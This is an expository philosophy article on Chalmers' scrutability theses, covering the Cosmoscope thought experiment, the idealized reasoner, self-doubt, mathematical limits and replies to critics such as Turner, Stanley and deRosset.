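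Chalmers calls Q a Fitchian truth, meaning a truth that would become false if someone properly investigated it. A simpler example is "Nobody has looked in this drawer today", if the only way to check is to look. He excludes Fitchian truths when he uses the Cosmoscope, an imaginary device for displaying the base, to argue for the inferential version.

Q is not a counterexample to the conditional version. Ana can suppose a base on which Napoleon had an even number of hairs and no person, living or dead, has any record or memory of a count. On this supposition, p is true and nobody knows it, so she can know that if the base holds, then Q is true. She still doesn't know p, because she doesn't know whether the base holds. Chalmers points out that the same reasoning applies whenever p and the claims about who knows p are both scrutable, and that it also applies to the a priori version.

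Chalmers argues that the paradox does not return when Ana knows that Q follows from the base. She would know Q if she also learned the base, but she cannot learn it. Assuming that nobody in the actual world believes the complete base, the base describes a world in which nobody believes it. If Ana came to believe it, she would be in a different world, and her belief would be false.

This answer protects the conditional version but creates a problem for the inferential one. If nobody could know the complete base, inferential scrutability from that base depends on what would be true if something impossible happened. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, *anything* would then be true, so every sentence would be inferentially scrutable from the complete base, including "water is XYZ". The inferential version is therefore informative only about bases that someone could know, which may leave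 out some truths.

Chalmers also considers a paradox aimed at scrutability itself. A person "scries" p if she derives p from the base truths, and the paradox concerns the sentence "p, and I do not scry p". If "the base truths" means those of our world, wherever the deriving takes place, a person in another world can scry p although p is false there, so Fitch's proof does not go through. If it means the base truths of whichever world the person is in, she cannot scry the sentence. But the conditional and a priori versions of scrutability only require that a truth be derivable from the base of the world where it is true, and the person who derives it may be in a different world.

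The sentence "This sentence is not scrutable from the base" is harder to dismiss. If it is true, it is an inscrutable truth, and if it is false, it is a scrutable falsehood. Chalmers compares it to the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and proposes to treat it however the Liar should be treated. That is reasonable, since a similar sentence arises for any thesis that says sentences are true exactly when they have some property.

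The surviving thesis is close to a weakened knowability thesis by Dorothy Edgington. She suggested that if p is true in the actual world, then someone in a *different* possible world could know that p is true in the actual one. That person would need some way to specify our world. Chalmers suggests that they could use a complete description of it and know that if the description holds, so does p.

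### Conclusive and generalized versions

Each of the three relations has a conclusive variant, which replaces "know" with "know with certainty". The ordinary relation can hold without the conclusive one in the Gettier case, where the short description does not quite guarantee that Smith's belief is justified. Chalmers grants that this refutes *conclusive* a priori scrutability from the short description, but he thinks it is a weak objection to ordinary a priori scrutability from a fuller one.

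The generalized version extends scrutability from the actual world to every scenario. On Chalmers' definition, there must be a compact class C such that any epistemically possible sentence S is scrutable from some epistemically possible part of C. "Water is XYZ" is false, but no one can rule it out a priori, so C has to include a description from which it follows. PQTI may be too small because it uses the vocabulary of our world's physics, and other scenarios may contain basic properties that vocabulary can't describe.

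Although the actual world is one of the scenarios, the generalized version does not immediately imply the ordinary a priori version. For a true sentence S, it guarantees only that S follows from some *possible* part of C, and this part might be false. The ordinary version does follow if there is a sentence D, perhaps infinitely long, that captures every truth. By the generalized thesis, D follows from some possible part of C, B. Since B is possible and D follows from it, D and B are possible together. D settles everything, including whether B holds, and it cannot exclude B, so B follows from D. Since D is true, B is also true, and every truth follows from B.

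Turner objects to the generalized version using the example of gunk, which is matter whose parts all have further parts. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that some questions about composite objects have no determinate answer, including whether there are any. Compositional nihilism says there are none, only atoms without parts. Nihilism rules out gunk, while gunk is plausibly possible if nihilism is false. So if it is indeterminate whether nihilism is true, it is also indeterminate whether gunk is possible. But Turner argues that if there actually were gunk, there would determinately be gunk. Gunk would then be determinately possible, and nihilism would not be indeterminate. Anyone who could know a priori that nihilism is indeterminate could therefore know a priori that there is no gunk. This result is uncomfortable because some philosophers think there may be good reasons to believe in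 gunk. A defender of the generalized thesis can avoid it by handling nihilism another way, but can then no longer easily answer hard questions about what exists by calling them indeterminate.

### Which version implies which

Suppose Ana is in a position to know that if C′ holds, then S does. If she then learns C, she can infer S. So conditional scrutability implies inferential scrutability as long as learning C does not make S false or take away her reasons for believing the conditional. Fitchian truths are the main exception.

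The reverse implication can fail even in simple cases. Suppose Ben has counted 62 coins in a jar, and Ana doesn't know he has. Let C be "The jar contains 62 coins" and S be "Somebody knows that the jar contains 62 coins". Both are true. If Ana learned C, she could infer S, because she would then know C herself. But she cannot infer S from merely *supposing* C. If she supposed the full PQTI instead, she could infer S in this case, because PQTI includes what Ben saw and did when he counted.

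Turner has found a more general problem, arising from vagueness, with arguing from the weaker versions to the stronger ones. If it is indeterminate whether Tom is bald, "Either Tom is bald or he isn't" is still true on many views. If every truth is scrutable, either "Tom is bald" or "Tom is not bald" must then be scrutable, which is implausible. To avoid this, Chalmers favours restricting the thesis to *determinate* truths. Turner argues that the restriction makes sense only if "Tom is bald, but it is indeterminate whether he is" is inconsistent. Otherwise a reasoner who worked out that the matter was indeterminate would still have something left to find out.

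If that sentence is inconsistent, someone who assumes that Tom is bald can infer that he is determinately bald. Conditional proof, which lets one conclude "if A, then B" after deriving B from the assumption A, then gives the conclusion that if Tom is bald, he is determinately bald. In the same way, if he is not bald, he is determinately not bald. Since he either is or isn't bald, the matter cannot be indeterminate, which contradicts the starting point. So conditional proof must be rejected. But Chalmers seems to rely on it when he moves from what Ana could infer from PQTI to what she could know conditionally, and from there to an a priori material conditional. Turner shows that without conditional proof, one of these two steps is invalid. Which step is invalid depends on whether "if p, then determinately p", read as an indicative conditional, is a logical truth.

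Turner also gives a case in which a base can be inferential without being a priori. The chair he is sitting in contains many precise lumps of matter that differ by a few atoms, and it is plausibly indeterminate which of them he is. For simplicity, suppose there are just two candidates, with complete physical descriptions F and G. A reasoner who takes up his perspective and learns "I am F" can infer "I am determinately F" and, from there, all the other determinate truths. The same is true of "I am G", so adding either claim to the rest of the base gives an inferential base. But if both were *a priori* bases, one could know a priori that, given the rest of the base, it is determinate which lump he is. That would rule out a priori that he has fuzzy boundaries. At least one of the two inferential bases is therefore not an a priori base.

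The case shows that Chalmers cannot move between the versions by logic alone, and that vagueness about what "I" refers to could affect the base itself. It does not show that "water is H2O" fails to be a priori scrutable, because conditional proof fails only for inferences that rely on determinacy, and Ana's reasoning about the liquid in her well does not seem to do that.

| Version | What the reasoner may use | What would refute it | What it implies |
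|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Knowledge of the base, along with everything else she knows | A truth she could not know even after learning the base, such as "p, and nobody knows that p" | Conditional, if supposing the base supports the same conclusions as knowing it |
| Conditional | The base as a supposition, along with her background knowledge | A truth she could reasonably doubt while supposing the base | Inferential, if learning the base would leave the truth true and her reasons intact; a priori, if she can turn all her background knowledge into suppositions |
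| A priori | The base as a supposition, with no justification from experience | A truth she could connect to the base only with the help of experience | Conditional, if her reason for believing the material conditional is not just that the base is improbable |
| Conclusive a priori | The same as for a priori, but she must reach certainty | A truth that the base leaves open to the slightest rational doubt | A priori, with no extra premise; conclusive conditional, if her credence in the base is above zero |
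| Generalized a priori | The same as for a priori, starting from a description of any scenario | A sentence that nobody can rule out a priori, but that follows from no possible description in the base vocabulary | A priori, if some sentence, perhaps infinitely long, captures every truth |

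## The ideal reasoner

The inferential, conditional and a priori scrutability theses all concern what someone would be in a position to know. PQTI gives the position of every particle at every time, so no human being could read it, remember it and reason from the whole of it. Chalmers therefore states all three theses in terms of the Laplacean intellect. Without some such idealization, each thesis would fail for nearly every truth.

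### What changes and what stays the same

The ideal reasoner has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. In *The Frontloading Argument*, Heck (2018) points out a further assumption that the reasoner can understand the description. For that she needs the concepts of a completed physics, which nobody has yet, and concepts of every kind of experience in Q, including the experiences of creatures very unlike her.

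Even if Leverrier's wife reasoned perfectly, she would still have the same evidence and everyday concepts she started with, so she would not learn from reasoning alone that Neptune disturbs the orbit of Uranus.

"Ideal" is harder to define. In a 2002 paper on conceivability, Chalmers counted a verdict as ideal if no better reasoning could defeat its justification. Martínez, in *Ideal Negative Conceivability and the Halting Problem*, stresses Chalmers' own condition that "better" must not simply mean "more likely to get the right answer". A scrutability thesis needs the same condition, because otherwise it would be trivial that an ideal reasoner could reach every truth.

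Kripke asked how anyone could know how they would answer an enormous sum if their head were full of extra brain matter. Martínez replies that we don't need to know this, because we can specify ideal addition by formally describing a machine that adds correctly, without mentioning brains. Chalmers also avoids relying on super-beings. In *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* he prefers to talk about what a subject, starting from her current state, ideally ought to believe, or about what she has a warrant to believe. He isn't sure whether a truly ideal reasoner is possible, or only a series of better and better ones.

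### The problem of self-doubt

Perfect reasoning doesn't bring certainty that one's reasoning is perfect, and this causes trouble for the conditional version. Chalmers imagines a drug that makes people incompetent at arithmetic. Let M be "57 + 65 = 122", and let U be "My judgments about M have at most a 50 percent chance of being correct". If John learns that he has taken the drug, it seems irrational for him to stay confident of M. If he has not taken it and merely supposes that he has, his credence in M on that supposition should be equally low. Now take a subject for whom U is true:

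1. PQTI implies U, so cr(U | PQTI) = 1.
2. On the supposition that U, the subject should not be confident of M, so cr(M | U) ≤ 0.5.
3. Nothing else in PQTI gives the subject a reason to be more confident of M.
4. Therefore cr(M | PQTI) ≤ 0.5.

M is true, but conditional scrutability requires a credence of 1, so M is not conditionally scrutable from PQTI.

Step 3 is doubtful for such an easy sum, because PQTI describes what pocket calculators display when someone enters 57 + 65, and John could trust them instead of himself. One could also add M to the base. But neither reply works if the drug disrupts *all* reasoning, since John would have to reason to use the calculators or the enlarged base. The argument also doesn't need the drug, because PQTI includes the fact that many people really are unreliable reasoners.

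Chalmers rejects the reply that an ideal John would be certain of M whatever he supposed about himself. Being certain of M while accepting that one's judgment about M is unreliable resembles asserting G. E. Moore's famous sentence "It is raining and I do not believe it is raining". Chalmers also doubts that an ideal reasoner could rule out U with certainty by observing through introspection how well she reasons. Even if she could, a supposition overrides evidence that conflicts with it. Someone looking at a blue sky can still ask what would follow if it is raining, and in answering would disregard the blue sky.

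David Christensen has noticed that the same problem affects logic. Suppose that a reasoner gives a credence of 0.001 to having taken an anti-logic drug, and that on this supposition her credence in a logical truth L is 0.5. Even if she is otherwise certain of L, her overall credence in it is

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9995

So if self-doubt counts, nobody should be certain even of logical truths, and conclusive scrutability is out of the question.

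### Insulated reasoning

Chalmers answers by distinguishing two kinds of rational principle. Ordinary principles of inference support believing M. A "level-crossing" principle, by which beliefs about one's own abilities limit one's other beliefs, supports suspending judgment. In John's case the level-crossing principle outweighs the ordinary ones. But one can imagine a reasoner, whom Chalmers calls Achilles, who sometimes ignores level-crossing principles. Achilles may believe that he is hopeless at arithmetic and keep doing it anyway. The asterisk in cr\* marks this insulated kind of rationality, so cr\*(M | U) can be 1 even though cr(M | U) is at most 0.5.

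Ignoring level-crossing principles is not enough. Suppose Achilles believes that a pill has made all his mathematical beliefs false. He proves Fermat's Last Theorem, notices that he now believes it, and infers that it is false. This inference uses only ordinary logic. Chalmers therefore forbids Achilles to introspect while reasoning this way. He also forbids perception, since Achilles could otherwise find out what he believes by watching his own behaviour.

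Achilles may still use beliefs that he formed earlier, and one of these might be that he will come to believe the theorem. Chalmers could exclude all earlier empirical beliefs, but conditional scrutability would then depend on the notion of the a priori, which he wants to avoid. He says instead that supposing he has taken the pill undermines Achilles' reasons for expecting to believe the theorem. (PQTI also contains information about what a drugged subject believes, but that is harmless. If all of John's mathematical beliefs really are false, a correct calculation will agree that they are.)

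The ban on introspection looks ad hoc, since Chalmers introduces it to block one unwanted inference, but it also avoids an absurd result. An ideal reasoner who could introspect could tell that she was one, so if a person's rational credences were those she would have as an ideal reasoner, everyone should be confident of being an ideal reasoner. Ignoring self-doubt is also standard practice in formal epistemology, where theorists give logical truths a credence of 1. If Achilles is otherwise fully rational, armchair reasoning that ignores self-doubt gives him at least as many true beliefs as he would have if he considered it, because any evidence that he reasons badly is misleading.

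However, "in a position to know" now means less than it seemed to. A proof of M gives John a warrant for believing M even after he takes the drug, but Chalmers concedes that John is in no position to take advantage of it. The insulated notion is suitable for asking what PQTI supports, but it would be bad advice for someone who may really be impaired.

The a priori version hardly needs this repair. M is a priori, so the material conditional "PQTI ⊃ M" is a priori too, whatever PQTI implies about drugs. Self-doubt threatens only the reasoner's certainty. It is less clear whether the inferential version needs the repair. A subject who learned from the base that she was unreliable about some class of sentences should apparently suspend judgment about them. Chalmers suggests that her unreliability may be a Fitchian truth, because investigating it properly would take ideal reasoning, and if she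 reasoned ideally she would no longer be unreliable. If that fails, he can use the insulated idealization here as well.

### How much mathematics can she do?

Even a reasoner with no self-doubt needs some way to reach the mathematical truths. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate can prove every truth about the whole numbers. Chalmers responds, as Stanley describes in *Constructing Meanings*, by giving the reasoner an infinite capacity for parallel reasoning. To evaluate "Every whole number is F", she checks 0, 1, 2 and so on all at once, and accepts the generalization if every instance is true. Logicians call this the omega rule, and it can settle every sentence of first-order arithmetic.

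Stanley objects that the real numbers would require uncountably many parallel checks, and that in set theory there are too many instances even to form a set. Alfred Tarski found a mechanical procedure that decides every first-order sentence about the reals that uses only addition, multiplication and order, so the objection about the reals applies only to richer theories, which have no such procedure.

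Martínez raises a similar difficulty using the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. An "oracle" that always gives the right answer would not count as a better reasoner, because it is defined only as giving right answers. Some imaginary computers that can carry out infinitely many steps solve the problem for ordinary programs, but they cannot solve it for computers like themselves. Martínez is arguing against the claim that whatever an ideal reasoner finds free of contradiction is possible, but the difficulty also applies to scrutability. No single machine of this kind could settle all mathematical truths. Chalmers could appeal to an endless series of ever stronger reasoners, but he would have to explain what makes each one better, other than that it gets more answers right.

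The Continuum Hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, is a test case. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither refute nor prove it. A being who could survey every set of real numbers, and every way of pairing off their members, could see whether there is a set of intermediate size. But it is disputed whether there is a definite totality of sets of real numbers to survey.

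Chalmers applies his three ways of handling hard cases to the continuum hypothesis, and Prelević (2021), in *The Chalmers Trilemma Re-examined*, rejects all of them. One is that the hypothesis may be indeterminate, so that there is no truth for the reasoner to miss. Prelević thinks this option is ambiguous. On some readings it departs from common mathematical practice and rests on weak analogies, and on others it has the same problems as the other two options. The appeal to practice isn't decisive, since some logicians, including Solomon Feferman, have argued that the hypothesis is not a definite mathematical problem. Chalmers would still need a reason, other than saving his thesis, to think the hypothesis indeterminate.

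The second option is that a new axiom will settle the matter. Prelević objects that this gives no good reason to believe that all truths about our world are scrutable from a *fixed* system of axioms. Gödel's theorem supports this objection, since adding one axiom to the standard ones leaves other sentences undecided. Chalmers could let the reasoner go on recognizing new axioms forever, but he would then have to argue that she could know each one a priori, rather than merely adopting it because it settles an open question.

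If neither option works, Chalmers would add the hypothesis or its negation to the base. Prelević says this makes the project empty. His objection is too strong for ordinary truths, because adding the Continuum Hypothesis to PQTI does not help anyone work out what water is. The objection is fairer for mathematics, since the hypothesis would be scrutable only because it was already in the base. In the generalized version, Chalmers would also have to accept that scenarios can differ in their mathematics. If neither the hypothesis nor its negation is a priori, both are epistemically possible, so the hypothesis is true in some scenarios and false in others. Yet most philosophers think mathematical truths could not have been false.

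### Limited thinkers

Stanley objects mainly to the use of scrutability in a theory of meaning. Gottlob Frege introduced the notion of sense partly to explain how a true identity statement can be informative. "77 × 33 = 2541" is informative to most people, but it is a priori, so both sides of the equation have the same primary intension. Chalmers replies that the sense of a complex expression is a structure built from the intensions of its parts. The two sides have different parts, so they have different senses.

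This does not help with *simple* expressions. Erwin Schrödinger proved that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two forms of quantum mechanics, are mathematically equivalent. Stanley finds it easy to imagine such a proof also showing that a simple term of one theory is equivalent to a simple term of the other. The two terms would then have the same intension, although it took a discovery to connect them. Chalmers suggests that an apparently simple term may have a complex sense, as a name introduced for the product of 77 and 33 arguably does. Stanley answers that Chalmers, who denies that most concepts can be broken down into definitions, has no principled way to tell when this is so. Chalmers can also allow that intensions are only one of several kinds of meaning and don't reflect every difference in informativeness. But Stanley thinks a mathematical discovery is as much a discovery as an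 empirical one, so an account of informativeness should treat them alike.

Heck agrees that the idealization is too extreme for us to learn much about human thought from it, and holds that no accurate account of human thought can leave out the work of deduction. Heck also doubts that we can use principles about evidence based on our own circumstances to work out what a "super-being" with concepts inaccessible to us could know.

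The best reply is that the idealization describes what a person's concepts commit her to, not how she thinks. In *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"*, Chalmers considers a boy who may be unable to say what his concept applies to even when he has the relevant information. For Chalmers, the test is whether ideal a priori reasoning with the boy's concepts would support the verdict. Someone who multiplies 77 by 33 wrongly will accept a correction, which suggests that her own concepts already determined the answer. In many empirical cases, an ordinary speaker is also close to an ideal reasoner. As the case of water showed, she can often give the verdict herself without taking in the whole of PQTI.

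This reply defends the scrutability theses and the use of primary intensions as a standard for correct judgment, but it doesn't answer Stanley's objection about what people believe. Before Schrödinger's proof, a physicist could reasonably have accepted a claim in the terms of one theory and doubted the equivalent claim in the terms of the other. If the terms were simple, their primary intensions would not explain why he accepted one claim and doubted the other.

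## The Cosmoscope and its argument

Nobody can imagine reasoning from a complete list of particle positions, so it is hard to judge directly what an ideal reasoner could work out from one. Chalmers therefore imagines giving an ordinary person a machine, the Cosmoscope, that stores PQI and presents it in a form she can explore. He writes that its purpose is "simply to make vivid" what an idealized reasoner could do with the same information. The machine leaves out the "that's-all" truth because a reasoner needs it mainly to rule things out, and the argument concerns ordinary truths, which are positive.

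### The five parts

A supercomputer stores the information and does any calculations the user wants, such as the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a room. Zoom tools show how matter is distributed in any region of space and time, perhaps as a hologram. A virtual reality device acquaints her with any experience that Q describes. A "you are here" marker conveys I by showing her which body is hers and which moment is the present. Simulation devices show what physical states and experiences would have followed under different circumstances. Donaldson compares the result to a science-fiction version of Google Maps.

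In *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*, deRosset (2015) says that the Cosmoscope's virtual reality device produces an *imaginative* experience with the same character as the original, so a user who wants to know what a burn victim felt does not have to be in agony herself. He adds that the zoom tools may need some redesign, since the microphysical truths of quantum mechanics would not take the form of a map of mass and energy. But P also contains macrophysical truths, so the machine can at least show where the larger bodies are.

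Users cannot search the Cosmoscope for murderers or kettles, because it does not process language and the base contains no such words. Chalmers thinks a reasonably intelligent person could still use it to find out who Jack the Ripper was. She would start from the marker, locate London, go back to the autumn of 1888 and watch the streets of Whitechapel until she saw one body push a thin, sharp piece of metal into another. She could then follow the first body home and listen for the sounds other people make to get its attention. She would have to judge for herself that she had witnessed a murder and that one of those sounds was the murderer's name.

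For the machine to answer "Is there water on Mars?", someone would first have to program it with knowledge of which physical things are water. A user who relied on its answer would be relying on that knowledge as well as on PQI. The argument requires her to judge for herself whether there is water on Mars.

### Empirical and conditional mode

In empirical mode, the user asks what her own world is like and believes what the Cosmoscope shows her. In conditional mode, she asks what is true *if* the world is as the Cosmoscope describes it. She does not have to believe the description, and it does not have to be true. The machine could show her a world in which the rivers contain XYZ.

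Conditional mode is easy to confuse with the simulation devices. In conditional mode, the user supposes that a whole description of the world is correct. The simulation devices show what would have happened in the described world if something in it had gone differently, and she can use them in either mode.

Empirical mode faces the demon's paradoxes of complexity and prediction, since a complete record of the world would have to include the machine's own memory and whatever the user does next. Chalmers therefore uses an incomplete Cosmoscope for this mode, which omits the user's present and near future. Omitting the present loses little, since she can learn about her present surroundings by looking around the room.

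How much the Cosmoscope must omit depends on what its user does with her knowledge. Chalmers' sample questions also include whether there will be a Third World War. Suppose the machine shows her a war that begins in forty years, and she persuades the governments involved to prevent it. The record was then false about a time well outside her near future. An incomplete Cosmoscope must therefore either omit everything she could affect or belong to someone who tells nobody what she sees.

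None of this matters in conditional mode. As deRosset notes, actual spacetime contains no Cosmoscope, so a situation in which someone uses one may be physically very different from the actual situation. The user should therefore conclude only that *if* the world is as the Cosmoscope represents it, there will be a war. The Cosmoscope can give a complete description of a world without Cosmoscopes.

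### The argument

The argument itself has two premises:

1. Every ordinary truth is scrutable from a Cosmoscope.
2. Whatever is scrutable from a Cosmoscope is scrutable from PQI.
3. So every ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI.

"Scrutable from a Cosmoscope" can be read in an inferential, conditional or a priori sense. On the inferential reading, it means that someone using a Cosmoscope in empirical mode would be in a position to know the truth. On the conditional reading, it means that someone using conditional mode is in a position to know that if the world is as the machine represents it, the truth holds. The a priori reading adds that her justification must not depend on experience. The argument is valid on any of these readings as long as all three lines use the same one. Chalmers offers it for the inferential and conditional versions, and argues for the a priori version separately.

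Brian Jonathan Garrett, who reviewed the book in 2013, cannot see how the first premise differs from the conclusion. On his reading, someone who uses a Cosmoscope is just someone who knows PQI and makes no mistakes in reasoning. If so, the first premise is already the claim that such a person can know every ordinary truth, and the second premise is redundant.

Garrett's reading leaves out what the Cosmoscope does for its user, who may be a person of normal intelligence and receives pictures, experiences and finished calculations. The reasoner in the conclusion has only the sentences of PQI and must work out the rest herself. The first premise is therefore about someone whose situation readers can imagine, and the second links that user to a reasoner whose situation they can't. Still, Garrett is right that the argument has limited force, because anyone who doubts that a description of molecules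 could settle what water is will have the same doubt about a hologram of molecules.

### From the machine to the base

The second premise is most secure on the conditional reading. An ideal reasoner can do the supercomputer's calculations herself, and she can work out from a list of positions what a scene would look like and then imagine it. The virtual reality device is harder to replace. A person who has never smelled ammonia could learn its smell from the Cosmoscope, but a reasoner who has only the sentences of Q needs the concept of that smell to understand them. The premise therefore depends on the generous assumption, which Heck noticed, that the ideal reasoner already has every concept the base uses.

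On the inferential reading, the premise has to be about an incomplete Cosmoscope and the conclusion about the correspondingly incomplete part of PQI, because nobody could learn the complete base. The user also needs to know that her machine is accurate, which she does not learn from PQI. She could test it by having it display the contents of a locked drawer and then opening the drawer. This extra knowledge is harmless because it only justifies her belief in what the machine shows, and someone who knew the base truths in another way would not need it.

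The a priori reading raises a different problem, because a Cosmoscope user gets all her information by perception. Looking at the display seems harmless in conditional mode, since she looks only to find out what to suppose, just as the reader of a Gettier case uses her eyes to read the story. But she presumably believes the supercomputer's calculations because such machines have been reliable, which she knows from experience. To have an a priori justification, she would have to redo all the calculations herself. Only an ideal reasoner could do that, so on this reading the first premise is no longer about anyone whose abilities readers can easily assess.

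### What the user can find out

deRosset works through an example that shows how much an ordinary user could do. She wants to know whether tomorrow will be hotter than today. If she knows that the temperature of a fluid is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, she has the machine compare the two days. If she doesn't know this, she can zoom in on the scientists who discovered it and, as deRosset puts it, look over their shoulders. She sees their experiments and can follow their reasoning, or use the supercomputer to check it. Since they were in a position to know what temperature is, it seems that she is too.

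In the same way, Ana could find out in 1700 that water is H2O. She could watch later chemists at work or zoom in on the liquid in her own well. She would have to learn to tell hydrogen from oxygen, but P describes the structure of their atoms, and the supercomputer can count them.

These cases support the first premise on the conditional reading. Readers imagine using the Cosmoscope and find that they could answer the question, which is the same kind of evidence as the verdict on Smith and the Ford. The Cosmoscope improves on a bare claim about ideal reasoners because it removes two bad reasons for doubting that PQI settles ordinary truths: that the base is too long to take in, and that lists of coordinates mean nothing to people.

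But a handful of cases does not show that *every* ordinary truth is scrutable from a Cosmoscope. deRosset complains that the book applies its abstract claims to too few concrete test cases. The general claim therefore depends mostly on two further arguments Chalmers gives, one from eliminating non-basic vocabulary and one from what people are able to know.

The cases also support the inferential reading, with two kinds of exception. A user in empirical mode cannot learn Fitchian truths, and she cannot use an incomplete Cosmoscope to learn truths about the region it omits, such as whether she will catch her train this evening.

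### Counterfactuals and fragile glasses

One objection to the first premise concerns truths such as "This glass is fragile". Whether a glass is fragile seems to depend on what would happen if someone struck it. PQI contains counterfactuals, but only in the vocabulary of physics and experience, which doesn't include "struck", "glass" or "break". So PQI appears to lack the counterfactual "If someone struck this glass, it would break".

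The simulation devices are supposed to close this gap. The user cannot ask what would happen if someone struck the glass, but she can specify a set-up in physical terms, such as a 200-gram steel ball hitting the body on the table at three metres per second. The machine shows her the body separating into a few hundred pieces, and she judges that this is a glass breaking. She can then try other balls, speeds and angles. If the body separates under most light blows, she can conclude that it is fragile. She does not need to define "strike" or "break" in physical terms, just as the reader of a Gettier case does not need a definition of "know".

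She doesn't need a definition of "fragile" either. A glass packed in thick foam is still fragile, even though it would survive the steel ball. A user who understands the word will see that she should run the simulation again without the foam. She can still judge correctly that the glass is fragile, even if such cases are counterexamples to a definition of "fragile" in terms of breaking when struck.

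Other counterfactuals are harder, such as "If the central bank had raised interest rates in March, house prices would have fallen". The bank could have raised its rates in countless physically different ways. One member of the committee might have changed her mind, or all of them might have. The user has to decide which of these possibilities are relevant, and the machine can't help her because it isn't equipped with the concept of a bank. Philosophers commonly hold that the relevant possibilities are those that depart least from what actually happened. Judging this takes the same everyday understanding of banks and committees that she uses elsewhere. If prices fall in all the relevant simulations, the counterfactual is true. If they fall in only half of them, it is unclear whether the counterfactual is true, and the thesis concerns only truths.

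The reply works for set-ups the user can describe in physical terms. It does not obviously work for Leuenberger's question about whether Ann's hand would have jerked back if her nerves had fired *without* pain, because no arrangement of particles specifies that the pain is absent. This limits what the simulation devices can show, but truths of this sort are very different from "This glass is fragile".

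### Cosmic hermeneutics

The idea of working out everything from a basic description is older than the Cosmoscope. Terence Horgan called it "cosmic hermeneutics" in *Supervenience and Cosmic Hermeneutics* (1984). *Herméneutique cosmique* (McLaughlin 2000) explains that Horgan distinguishes two tasks for Laplace's demon. Calculating the motions of all bodies is "cosmic number crunching". Knowing *all* the facts also requires cosmic hermeneutics, which is working out the facts about everything else from the physical facts. "Hermeneutics" traditionally means the interpretation of texts, and the word suits the Cosmoscope too, since its supercomputer does the number crunching and the user does the interpretation.

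McLaughlin asks what the demon would need besides the physical facts if those facts determine everything. Most of his answers have counterparts in PQTI or in the idealized reasoner. The exception is that the demon would apparently have to know which everyday things are identical to which microscopic ones, for instance that water is H2O.

Chalmers and Jackson point out that Horgan's own version lets the demon use identities that people can know only from experience. McLaughlin sees no conflict between allowing these identities and claiming that physical facts determine all the others. If water is H2O, it could not have been anything else, so the identity is not an extra contingent fact that the physical facts fail to fix.

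Chalmers cannot include a separate identity for every ordinary kind of thing in his base, because the base would no longer be compact. The Cosmoscope is meant to show that the demon doesn't need these identities, because someone who looks at the liquid in the rivers can work them out. This seems right for the conditional version, since a modern user can rely on the identities she already knows and Ana can discover them with the machine.

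For the a priori version, how the user reasons matters as much as whether she succeeds. Watson's *Emergence and Cosmic Hermeneutics* (2013) draws on Jackson's work to describe one way an ideal reasoner might find the identities by reflection alone. The reasoner considers how a concept applies in every possible case and lists the characteristic role of whatever falls under it. She then replaces the ordinary terms in that list with "there is something that..." and searches the base for whatever fills the role, or comes closest to filling it. A Cosmoscope user takes a shortcut by recognizing things by sight, imagining other people's experiences and interpreting what they say. Watson proposes asking which cognitive resources the ideal reasoner would need for the deduction. This question is pressing for the Cosmoscope because it is not obvious that all the resources its user draws on are a priori.

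deRosset's objection to the a priori version concerns one such resource. Suppose it is a priori that temperature is whatever best plays a certain causal role, such as making things feel hot. The Cosmoscope shows the user that molecular motion seems to play this role. But it gives her no information about non-physical substances, so it cannot show her that there is no "caloric fluid" that plays the role better. Such a fluid might even gather around chilli peppers and explain why hot sauce feels hot when its molecules are moving no faster than usual. The user will dismiss this, and so did the scientists whose shoulders she looked over. According to deRosset, they are entitled to dismiss it because they may assume that the causes of these effects have a simple structure.

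In the conditional version, she may rely on that assumption even if her reason for accepting it comes from experience. In the a priori version, the assumption must either be a priori or follow a priori from the base, perhaps with the help of the "that's-all" truth. Watching her use the machine doesn't reveal which of these conditions holds, if either does. The thought experiment therefore supports conditional scrutability but only illustrates the a priori version.

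## The argument from elimination

Chalmers' argument from elimination is meant to cover every ordinary truth at once. A scrutability claim would fail if a reasoner took PQI for granted and still couldn't be certain of some ordinary truth M. There would then have to be a coherent story in which everything in PQI is true and M is false. If she can rule out every such story, she can be certain of M.

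1. If an ordinary truth M is not conclusively a priori scrutable from PQI, some coherent hypothesis keeps everything in PQI true and makes M false.
2. For ordinary truths, there is no such hypothesis.
3. So every ordinary truth is conclusively a priori scrutable from PQI.

A hypothesis is coherent in this sense if a priori reasoning, however good, could not rule it out with certainty. That makes the first premise close to a definition, because ruling out "PQI and not M" with certainty amounts to being certain of "PQI ⊃ M".

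The second premise then nearly restates the conclusion. But it requires a critic to go beyond a general doubt about scrutability and describe a hypothesis that survives elimination. People go wrong about ordinary things in a fairly small number of ways, and one can check each against the base.

### Water in a glass

Ana looks at a glass and says, "There is water in front of me." P includes the truths that 250 grams of liquid are at a certain place, that nearly all of it is H2O, and that the same liquid fills the rivers and has fallen as rain all her life. Q specifies how it looks and tastes to Ana and to everyone else who drinks it. I identifies one subject as Ana and one moment as now, so she can work out that the liquid is forty centimetres from *her* eyes. Without I, she could conclude only that there is water in front of somebody at some time.

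Ana can now judge that her sentence is true without a definition of "water". "Liquid that is mostly H2O" would be a poor definition, because a cup of tea may contain a larger proportion of H2O than a cup of seawater, yet people call only the seawater "water". PQI covers the leaves, the kettle-shaped body and what people do with the drink, and Ana can take all of this into account without a rule for doing so.

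Polger doubts that such judgments are a priori. Chalmers models them on readers' verdicts about Gettier cases. Polger admits that he has no rival account of how readers reach those verdicts, but he thinks they could be reasoning in several different ways. If Ana's verdict on the glass draws on experience without her noticing, she may still be right to rule out the hypothesis that the liquid isn't water, but she would not be ruling it out a priori. The argument would then support only conditional scrutability.

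### Four ways to be wrong

Ana might be hallucinating or looking at a hologram of a glass. P rules out both possibilities, because it specifies that there is a quarter of a kilogram of liquid where there would be only air if either were true.

The past might be very different from what Ana thinks. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. In that case she did not drink water yesterday, and perhaps the thing in her garden isn't an oak, if an oak has to have grown. P rules out this hypothesis too, because it describes every moment, not only the present, and Q likewise covers Ana's past experiences.

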